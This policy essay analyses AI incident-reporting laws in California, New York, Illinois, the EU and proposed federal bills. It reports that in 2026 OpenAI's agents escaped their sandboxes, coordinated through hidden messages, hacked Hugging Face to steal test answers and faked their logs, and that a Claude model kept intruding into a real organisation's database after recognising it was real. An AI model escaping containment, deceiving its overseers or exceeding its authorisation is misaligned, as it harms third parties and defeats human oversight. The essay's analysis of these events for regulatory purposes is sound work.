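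Whether individuals can refuse to report depends largely on what triggers the duty. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court let a gambler refuse to register for a federal gambling tax, because gambling was a crime almost everywhere and registering amounted to a confession. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, it upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and leave their names. Most accidents are not crimes, and the law applied to all drivers rather than to a group already suspected of crime. A law that required Tarn's engineers to report "any release of toxic gas" would resemble the driving law, while a duty to report "any criminal breach of the safety rules" would be much closer to the gambling tax.

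The leading European case is *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over another drinks company, Distillers, in 1986. Government inspectors suspected that Guinness had illegally propped up its share price during the bid, and questioned him nine times. He could have been imprisoned for up to two years if he had refused to answer. At his trial, prosecutors read transcripts of the interviews to the jury over three days, and he was convicted.

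The European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to four that using Saunders's compelled answers to convict him had made the trial unfair, but it did not object to the inspectors' compulsory questions. The government argued that the complexity of corporate fraud and the strong public interest in prosecuting it justified relaxing the right against self-incrimination. The court replied that the right applied to all crimes, simple or complex. Parliament changed the law in 1999 to stop prosecutors from using such answers in most criminal trials, though British courts left Saunders's convictions in place.

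The court made an exception for material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or documents seized under a warrant. An order for production usually obtains documents that already exist, like Tarn's gas-cloud test, whereas a standing duty often makes someone write a new account of what went wrong, which is much more like Saunders's answers. So self-incrimination is a bigger problem for standing duties than for orders, at least when the duty falls on an individual.

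### Trading evidence for candour

The usual solution is use protection, where the law compels the report but bars its use as evidence against the person who made it. Germany applies this to data breaches, which organisations must report to a regulator, normally within 72 hours. The regulator may not use the report to fine the organisation unless the organisation consents. The AI Incident Reporting Act also includes use protection.

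If Tarn reports a leak, a prosecutor cannot read the report to a jury, but can still use evidence from other sources, such as the hospital's records, the neighbours' testimony and Tarn's maintenance logs. This answers the objection that the rule shelters wrongdoers, since a company that has poisoned a river could rush to report it and make its confession useless in court.

Use protection might even increase the penalties that wrongdoers pay for the original wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose the fine for Tarn's leak is $1 million and the fine for concealing it is another $4 million. If Tarn says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will discover both, so silence costs $500,000 on average. If Tarn reports the leak without use protection, the chance of the $1 million fine rises to 90 per cent, and reporting costs $900,000 on average. With use protection, the regulator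 must find other evidence, which it does 40 per cent of the time, so reporting costs $400,000. Protection therefore makes reporting cheaper than silence, and if Tarn reports, the average fine for the leak itself rises from $100,000 to $400,000.

Tarn therefore reports only if it has use protection. It then pays for the leak 40 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and the regulator always learns about it. If the regulator would discover 30 per cent of concealed leaks, however, silence would cost Tarn $1.5 million on average, and it would report without protection. The case for use protection is thus strongest when silence is hard to detect, as it was under section 8(e), and weak for a crash on a city street.

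Narrow protection prevents only the report itself from being used against the person who made it, so a regulator can still use other evidence that the report leads it to. Broader protection also covers that derived evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government must give the broader protection if it wants to compel individuals to testify despite their Fifth Amendment privilege. Prosecutors then have the burden of proving that their evidence came from an independent source.

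That burden can be very hard to meet. Congress gave the White House aide Oliver North this protection in 1987 so that it could question him about secret arms sales to Iran, and he testified on national television. A jury convicted him on three counts in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. They would have had a better chance if the committee had heard North in private and kept his testimony from the witnesses.

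US companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so legislators can give them the narrow kind of protection. If DuPont had reported its blood tests in 1981 under such a rule, the EPA could not have used the covering letter against it, but could have demanded the test results and used those. Individual employees need the broader kind if a law makes them report facts that might convict them. As with orders for production, it is usually simpler to put the duty on the company, because it cannot claim the privilege.

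Any rule that stops prosecutors from using a report against whoever filed it also needs an exception for lies, as the US law on compelled testimony has for perjury and false statements. Under a rule without that exception, prosecutors could not have used Cruise's report to prove that it was false.

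## AI risk-reporting laws in force and proposed

The companies that build the most capable AI models already have standing duties to report in California and the European Union. California's governor announced the signing of SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois will add reporting duties on January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois based much of its law on California's and New York's, and long passages are identical.

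The EU's AI Act has bound these companies since August 2025. Most of the large ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, updated its guide comparing the four regimes in late July 2026. According to the guide, the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to its separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI.

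The state laws cover frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but most of the other duties apply only to "large" ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

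### What companies must report

Under the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
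- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to produce such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

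Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone has suffered harm. The chemical law described earlier requires companies to report evidence of a risk, but the state AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone used the stolen model to hurt people, and by then it might be impossible to tell which model they had used. An autonomous cyberattack that cost banks $400 million but injured nobody would probably not be reportable either, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

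A narrow reporting trigger spares companies from reporting every odd thing a model does and officials from reading about it. But thefts of model weights are rare and dangerous enough that a report of each one would be worth reading.

The Code of Practice covers more. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt.

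### Deadlines and contents

California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. A company that is still investigating could say that it has discovered strange logs but not yet an incident. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closes this gap by giving the company 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

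The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same 72-hour deadline but counts it either from that moment or from when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred. A company could therefore hold worrying evidence for a month and still argue that it met the deadline because it reported within 72 hours of its formal conclusion. A court might well reject this argument, since it would make the first starting point redundant, but Illinois avoided the problem by leaving out the second.

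In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's incident report form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The company may add to its report later but doesn't have to. Cruise could have described its robotaxi crash in a short and plain statement without mentioning that the car dragged a pedestrian, although the state laws separately prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's Code requires a company to explain the chain of events and the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

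Large developers also have to send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because the public reports are due only on release, and a company may use a powerful model for months before then. The summaries are due quarterly by default, but in California the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to the change.

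| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
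| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Safety measures and sensitive commercial information |
| Who must prove that a redaction is justified | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which outsider sees the full text | Nobody named | Nobody named | An auditor hired by the developer | AI Office |
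| Closed hearing on a disputed redaction | None | None | None | None |

### Who can check a redaction

The state laws treat secrecy in two quite different ways, depending on who will read the document.

A company reporting an incident to a state has no right to withhold details on grounds of secrecy, but it has less need to because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Like a class claim, the exemption covers every incident report, whatever it contains. Officials can share reports with other parts of government, including the legislature in California and Illinois. Officials in those two states must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York leaves this to its officials' discretion. Neither California nor Illinois requires its legislature to keep the reports secret.

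Two of the exemptions contain apparent drafting mistakes. New York exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under section 30, but that section does not concern employees, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Courts will probably read both provisions as the legislators intended, but a journalist seeking the documents could argue that the exemptions as written do not cover them.

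A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It may redact from either document whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

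The developer must justify a redaction, but only to its readers, who cannot see what it removed. Neither California nor New York provides for any official to receive the full text or review the redactions. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, which may be why the developer has to keep it, but a lawsuit would start only if somebody suspected that the redaction was improper. The laws do not settle who would have the burden of proof in that lawsuit. A judge could make the state prove that the redaction was unnecessary, or treat the permission to redact as an exception and make the developer prove that it applies.

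Illinois comes closer to a real test of redactions, perhaps by accident. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10 of the Act. The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Section 10 requires redactions to be necessary, so an auditor who found that a developer had redacted an embarrassing page without good reason should report it as a deviation.

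However, the auditor cannot order the developer to restore the page, and the developer may redact the audit report before sending it to the state. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. This omission is strange because the state cannot find unreported incidents by itself.

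The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position than California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model before it reaches the European market, and publish at most a summary. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand further documents and fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading answers. California's SB 53 contains no such power, so nothing in it obliges a company to answer even an obvious question that its report leaves open.

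### Fines and burdens of proof

The state fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Even if the state were certain to discover an unreported incident, the fine would not deter a company that expected to lose more than $1 million by reporting. Delaying a major release by a few days could cost more than that. The EU's maximum is much larger, at $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

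The state laws also require frontier developers with revenue below $500 million to report incidents, but set no fine for those that don't. This gap matters because a start-up can raise enough money to train a very large model long before it has customers.

The state laws reverse the burden of proof only in claims by employees. Suppose a safety researcher in California warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk and the company then dismisses her. She must first prove on the balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in American law) that the warning contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the balance of probabilities and beyond reasonable doubt, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The company would lose if the judge thought it 60 per cent likely that she would have lost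 her job in a planned round of layoffs.

A reversed burden is sensible when a safety researcher challenges her dismissal, since the company knows why it dismissed her and she can only infer it. The same reasoning applies to redactions, because the company knows what it removed and why. But while a California developer must meet a high standard of proof to justify the dismissal, the law states no standard for justifying the deletion of her findings from a published report.

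The reversed burden applies only in suits by "covered" employees, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 gives such employees similar protection but does not reverse the burden, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to bar retaliation against anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315. METR notes that this amendment does not specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press. That protection would be much broader than the Canadian defence for leakers, which normally requires them to complain internally first.

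One EU rule also comes close to reversing the burden of proof. A company that declines to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta has, must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Signing the Code is therefore partly a way to avoid having to prove compliance by other means.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

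The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would fix several weaknesses of the state laws. Companies would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anybody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report after forming a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too. The maximum fine would still be $1 million, but it would apply to each day of a violation, so a company that hid an incident for a year could owe $365 million. Every frontier developer would be liable.

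The bill also provides for something like a closed hearing, which none of the state laws does. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures. They would publish its reports, with redactions only where "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide the review and could examine the full report in camera.

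This is the closest any of these AI laws or bills comes to the 1994 Australian bill, but most of the differences make it weaker. A political appointee would decide instead of a judge. The Under Secretary could also both make a complaint and rule on it. Journalists, researchers and congressional committees could not ask for a review. The bill does not specify who must prove that the redaction is justified, so a doubtful case would depend on the Under Secretary's instincts.

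On the other hand, the procedure is quick and nobody has to stand trial. The verification organisation must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the reviewer would already have the document and the developer couldn't stall by refusing to hand it over. If the developer published a version with excessive redactions, it would apparently be breaking the Act and could owe $1 million a day.

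The review covers only these assessment reports. For its other published documents, a developer would send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which is better than the state laws, but the bill has no procedure for disputing the developer's redactions. The bill also adds a new ground for redaction, protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". There is a good argument for this, since a detailed account of how a model refuses to help with weapons could show people how to get around the refusals, but what the public most needs to know is whether those mechanisms work.

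The bill gives incident reports oddly weak protection from public disclosure. Its exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only material disclosed under section 5, on verification, while incident reports come under section 4. The Under Secretary would have to restrict access to the reports, and the general exemption for confidential business information would protect many of them, but a company would still have less assurance of confidentiality than under the state laws.

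Section 8 does explicitly place a burden of proof on the government. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. That is fair to a company whose main product the government has just shut down. It also shows that the drafters knew how to assign a burden of proof.

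### Federal preemption of state reporting

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" could lead to a dispute, because California would argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new.

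The timing is a more serious problem. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create the system for reporting incidents, and developers would have a year before they had to publish a framework. If the clause does override the state laws, developers could go about six months with no duty to report incidents to any state and no federal system for reporting them. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

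The state laws already offer a gentler solution. Each allows a federal reporting rule to be designated if it is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. In New York, the developer would also send the state a copy of each federal report. Companies could follow a single set of reporting rules, and the states could still enforce the duty to report if the federal government stopped enforcing its rule.

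A more cautious 269-page draft, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, would have ended both the federal safety rules and the freeze on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so it would not force Congress to find out whether federal reporting works.

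The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and the Democrats will then control both chambers, so the next version will depend more on Trahan and her party than on Obernolte. It may also go through a different committee. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders oppose one.

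### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A second federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), deals only with reporting. Sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models it covers, based mainly on what they can do rather than how much computing went into them. Developers would have seven days to report an event after they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred.

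Its reporting trigger is by far the widest. It covers attempted thefts of model weights that had a credible prospect of success, and evidence that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model that showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research would also be reportable if this might have serious implications for security or public safety. Near misses, where only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm, would be reportable too. Including them is valuable because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters and happen more often.

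The bill may go too far in covering any behaviour, however minor, in which a model tries to "circumvent safeguards" or obtain unauthorised access to tools. A company might have to report a coding assistant that tried a blocked command, failed and tried another, and a large company could see this thousands of times a day. The Secretary could set a threshold for seriousness by regulation, and the bill does call for rules that avoid undue burdens. Without a threshold, officials would struggle to find the serious reports among the trivial ones.

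The Secretary could also issue subpoenas, inspect records and take testimony under oath to check whether companies were complying. Like the chemical law, the bill combines a standing duty with orders for production. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. Supplementary reports would go to the same people within 30 days. But the bill sets no deadline for passing on an initial report that describes no such risk, which looks like a drafting error. Congress might never hear of that report unless the company later supplemented it.

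In return for this candour, developers' reports would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and submitting one would not waive a company's trade-secret protection. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could still hold the company liable for the underlying event if they proved it with information "obtained independently of the report".

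The word "independently" makes this protection fairly broad, since a company could object to evidence that officials found by following up its report. Congress does not have to give companies this much protection, because they have no privilege against self-incrimination. The engineers who would write the reports do have that privilege, but the bill protects only "the covered model developer".

The exception for lies may also be too narrow. Officials could use a report to enforce the Act's own requirements, so they could presumably fine a company for filing a false one. But prosecutors charged Cruise under general criminal law, and the bill appears to bar them from using a false report as evidence in a similar case.

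Another clause would prevent any government from using the submitted information to "regulate" the developer, except to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The exception nearly cancels the prohibition, because preventing risks to public safety is the main reason to regulate AI developers. Companies would rely on the prohibition and agencies on the exception, and courts would have to decide which applied.

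The bill does not preempt the state reporting laws. If a state relied on information from a federal report, a company could object under the bill's restrictions, but the state could answer that it had received a separate report under its own law.

### Compelled speech

Opponents can also challenge any American disclosure law under the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts usually allow a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, such as a list of ingredients, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. But when a law makes a company express opinions on a controversial subject, the state must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails.

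*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how courts can apply the stricter test to a transparency law. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The Attorney General published the reports. A federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because a company that defines hate speech is taking a position on a contested political question. The court said the state could have used a narrower requirement, such as making companies disclose whether they moderated such content at all. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the provisions.

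An AI developer could bring a similar case against SB 53. The law requires it to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, and experts disagree sharply about how to decide that. But the state would have a better argument than it had in *X Corp.*, because the framework describes how a company handles the physical dangers of its own product, which is closer to a safety manual than to a political opinion. SB 53 also lets the company choose its own thresholds. Several of the required disclosures are plainly factual, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports.

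xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested the argument against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is encouraging for SB 53, but it was a preliminary decision by a trial court. Obernolte and Trahan's wider package could also make the dispute irrelevant, since Saxena reports that its separate preemption clause would reach AB 2013.

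Confidential reports to a regulator are easier to defend than compelled publication. A company that tells the Office of Emergency Services about an escaped model isn't being made to deliver the state's message to its customers. Governments have long required such private reports, including tax returns and the notices chemical companies send the EPA. There is also probably no narrower way for a state to learn about a hidden danger than to require a report from the company that knows about it.

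But a reporting duty can be unconstitutional even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. The law kept the assessments out of the public record, but the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about which content was harmful and act as censors for the state.

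Incident reports are probably safe under that decision because they state facts, such as that someone copied a model's weights. The quarterly summaries of internal risk are more open to challenge because they contain judgements about what might go wrong. However, the developer has to summarise only assessments it has already made, and these concern what its models might do, not whether someone's speech is harmful. A law that requires companies to disclose events, test results and existing documents will be easier to defend than one that requires them to write new opinions about the dangers they pose.

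## How the reporting laws met the AI incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems. California officials concluded that the law had not required a report.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

From May to July, OpenAI trained and tested several models in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, got around these restrictions and left messages for one another. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. Agents also gained full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's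 research network.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On July 5, after the agents' heavy activity caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation. The team closed some of the routes the agents had used, and testing resumed. But the people leading the response did not know that agents were coordinating, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

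Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. OpenAI connected its tests to the attack the next day, told Hugging Face, and announced this publicly on July 21.

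### Claude in three outside organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, first in April. A misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. Claude mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, an older model recognised that its target was real but carried on, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the organisation's live data.

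Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

On August 10, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told a California legislative hearing that no customer data was affected, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Given the database, Guru presumably meant only the data of Anthropic's own customers, but a legislator who had not read the company's post could easily have thought the statement covered other companies' customers too.

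| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion into the victims' systems | July 10–11 | April |
| First known warning inside the developer | Late May | July 23 |
| Developer identified the intrusion | July 20 | July 23–24 |
| How the victims found out | Hugging Face detected it by July 16 | Anthropic contacted them on July 27 |
| Developer told the public | July 21 | July 30 |
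| Report required by SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Apparently not |

Both companies volunteered this information, and Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters later tied OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it, though it is unclear when the company learned of it.

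### The definition of an incident

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody suggested the damage approached $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

The category for deceptive models is less clear, because it does not require harm. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated alongside it, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts tests designed to produce such deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability, so the exemption probably did not apply.

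A court could have ruled either way on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the law requires. Stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people, but the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

Snow's answer may also have been premature, since METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarised the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted the deception category. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving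 an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why this incident did not qualify.

The Claude incidents fit California's definition less well, because Claude was not trying to deceive Anthropic and nobody was hurt. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, and they would not have helped anyway because they use California's definitions. The EU's Code of Practice was more likely to apply, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But it is debatable whether those include a model's attack on somebody else, and whether the code covers a research model that never reached the market. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules until August 2.

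The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made in response to the bill's opponents. One limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits. The audits were due to start in 2030, too late to catch anything in 2026.

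State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he made the claim. But SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, so its effect would not have depended entirely on one definition.

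### Proposals to widen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes these as cases where a model could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

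OpenAI's definition of a "serious incident" would cover the intrusions into Hugging Face and probably those into the three organisations that Claude entered. But the duty proposed in the passage Engadget quotes is to monitor, not to tell the state what the monitoring finds. The definition also leaves out attacks on the developer's own systems. If the agents had taken over OpenAI's research computers and stopped there, OpenAI would have had no "serious incident" to report under its own definition, though many people would find that takeover more worrying than the intrusions into other organisations.

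On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The results appeared on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for:

- wider incident reporting
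- baseline safety standards set by the state, with independent testing throughout a model's development and use
- verified plans for shutting models down, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
- a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. Newsom had suggested a special session, but his term ends in January 2027, so his successor may well have to decide.

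"Loss of control" would also be a risky reporting trigger by itself. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude had done roughly what its instructions asked while believing that the targets were fake. That is a reasonable account of the cause, but it would also be a convenient reason not to file a report, and the owner of the database has the same interest in knowing whatever the cause. A trigger based on what the model did, such as entering a system without permission, would be harder to dispute. It should also cover unauthorized entry into the developer's own systems.

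Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law requires the Department of Technology to review some of its definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. Under the text in AGORA, the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. It doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in 2026.

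### What the companies did not notice

Even under a better definition, Anthropic would not have filed a report in April, May or June, because it did not know what had happened. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't read its test records never has to report what is in them. Compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI has suggested, would help with this.

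OpenAI had good monitoring tools but had not applied them to these tests. The attack lasted about four days, and OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system with hindsight before running it on the old records.

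OpenAI's case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. One team saw warning signs in late May, but the people who ran the July response did not know of the messages. If the reporting deadline ran from when any employee had reason to suspect an incident, the company would have had to put together what its teams knew much sooner. If the deadline ran only from when senior managers understood the incident, a badly organised company could gain time. At Cruise, by contrast, employees knew the important fact, but the report still omitted it.

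OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later, and Anthropic found its own incidents by the following day. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports within government but does not mention sharing them with other developers. Its annual public summary is anonymised and could arrive many months later. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report in late May, Anthropic might have learned nothing from it. A reporting law should therefore let officials promptly warn other companies, with the sensitive details removed.

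Outsiders still know much less about OpenAI's mistakes than about its models' behaviour. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days of activity from June 26 to July 13, a period that excluded the warning signs of May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The company deserves credit for allowing an investigation that no law required, but a developer that chooses its investigator can also choose which questions the investigator asks. Members of Congress also demanded key records, with little success.

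### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once a company includes it in its framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke this rule at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with matching safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

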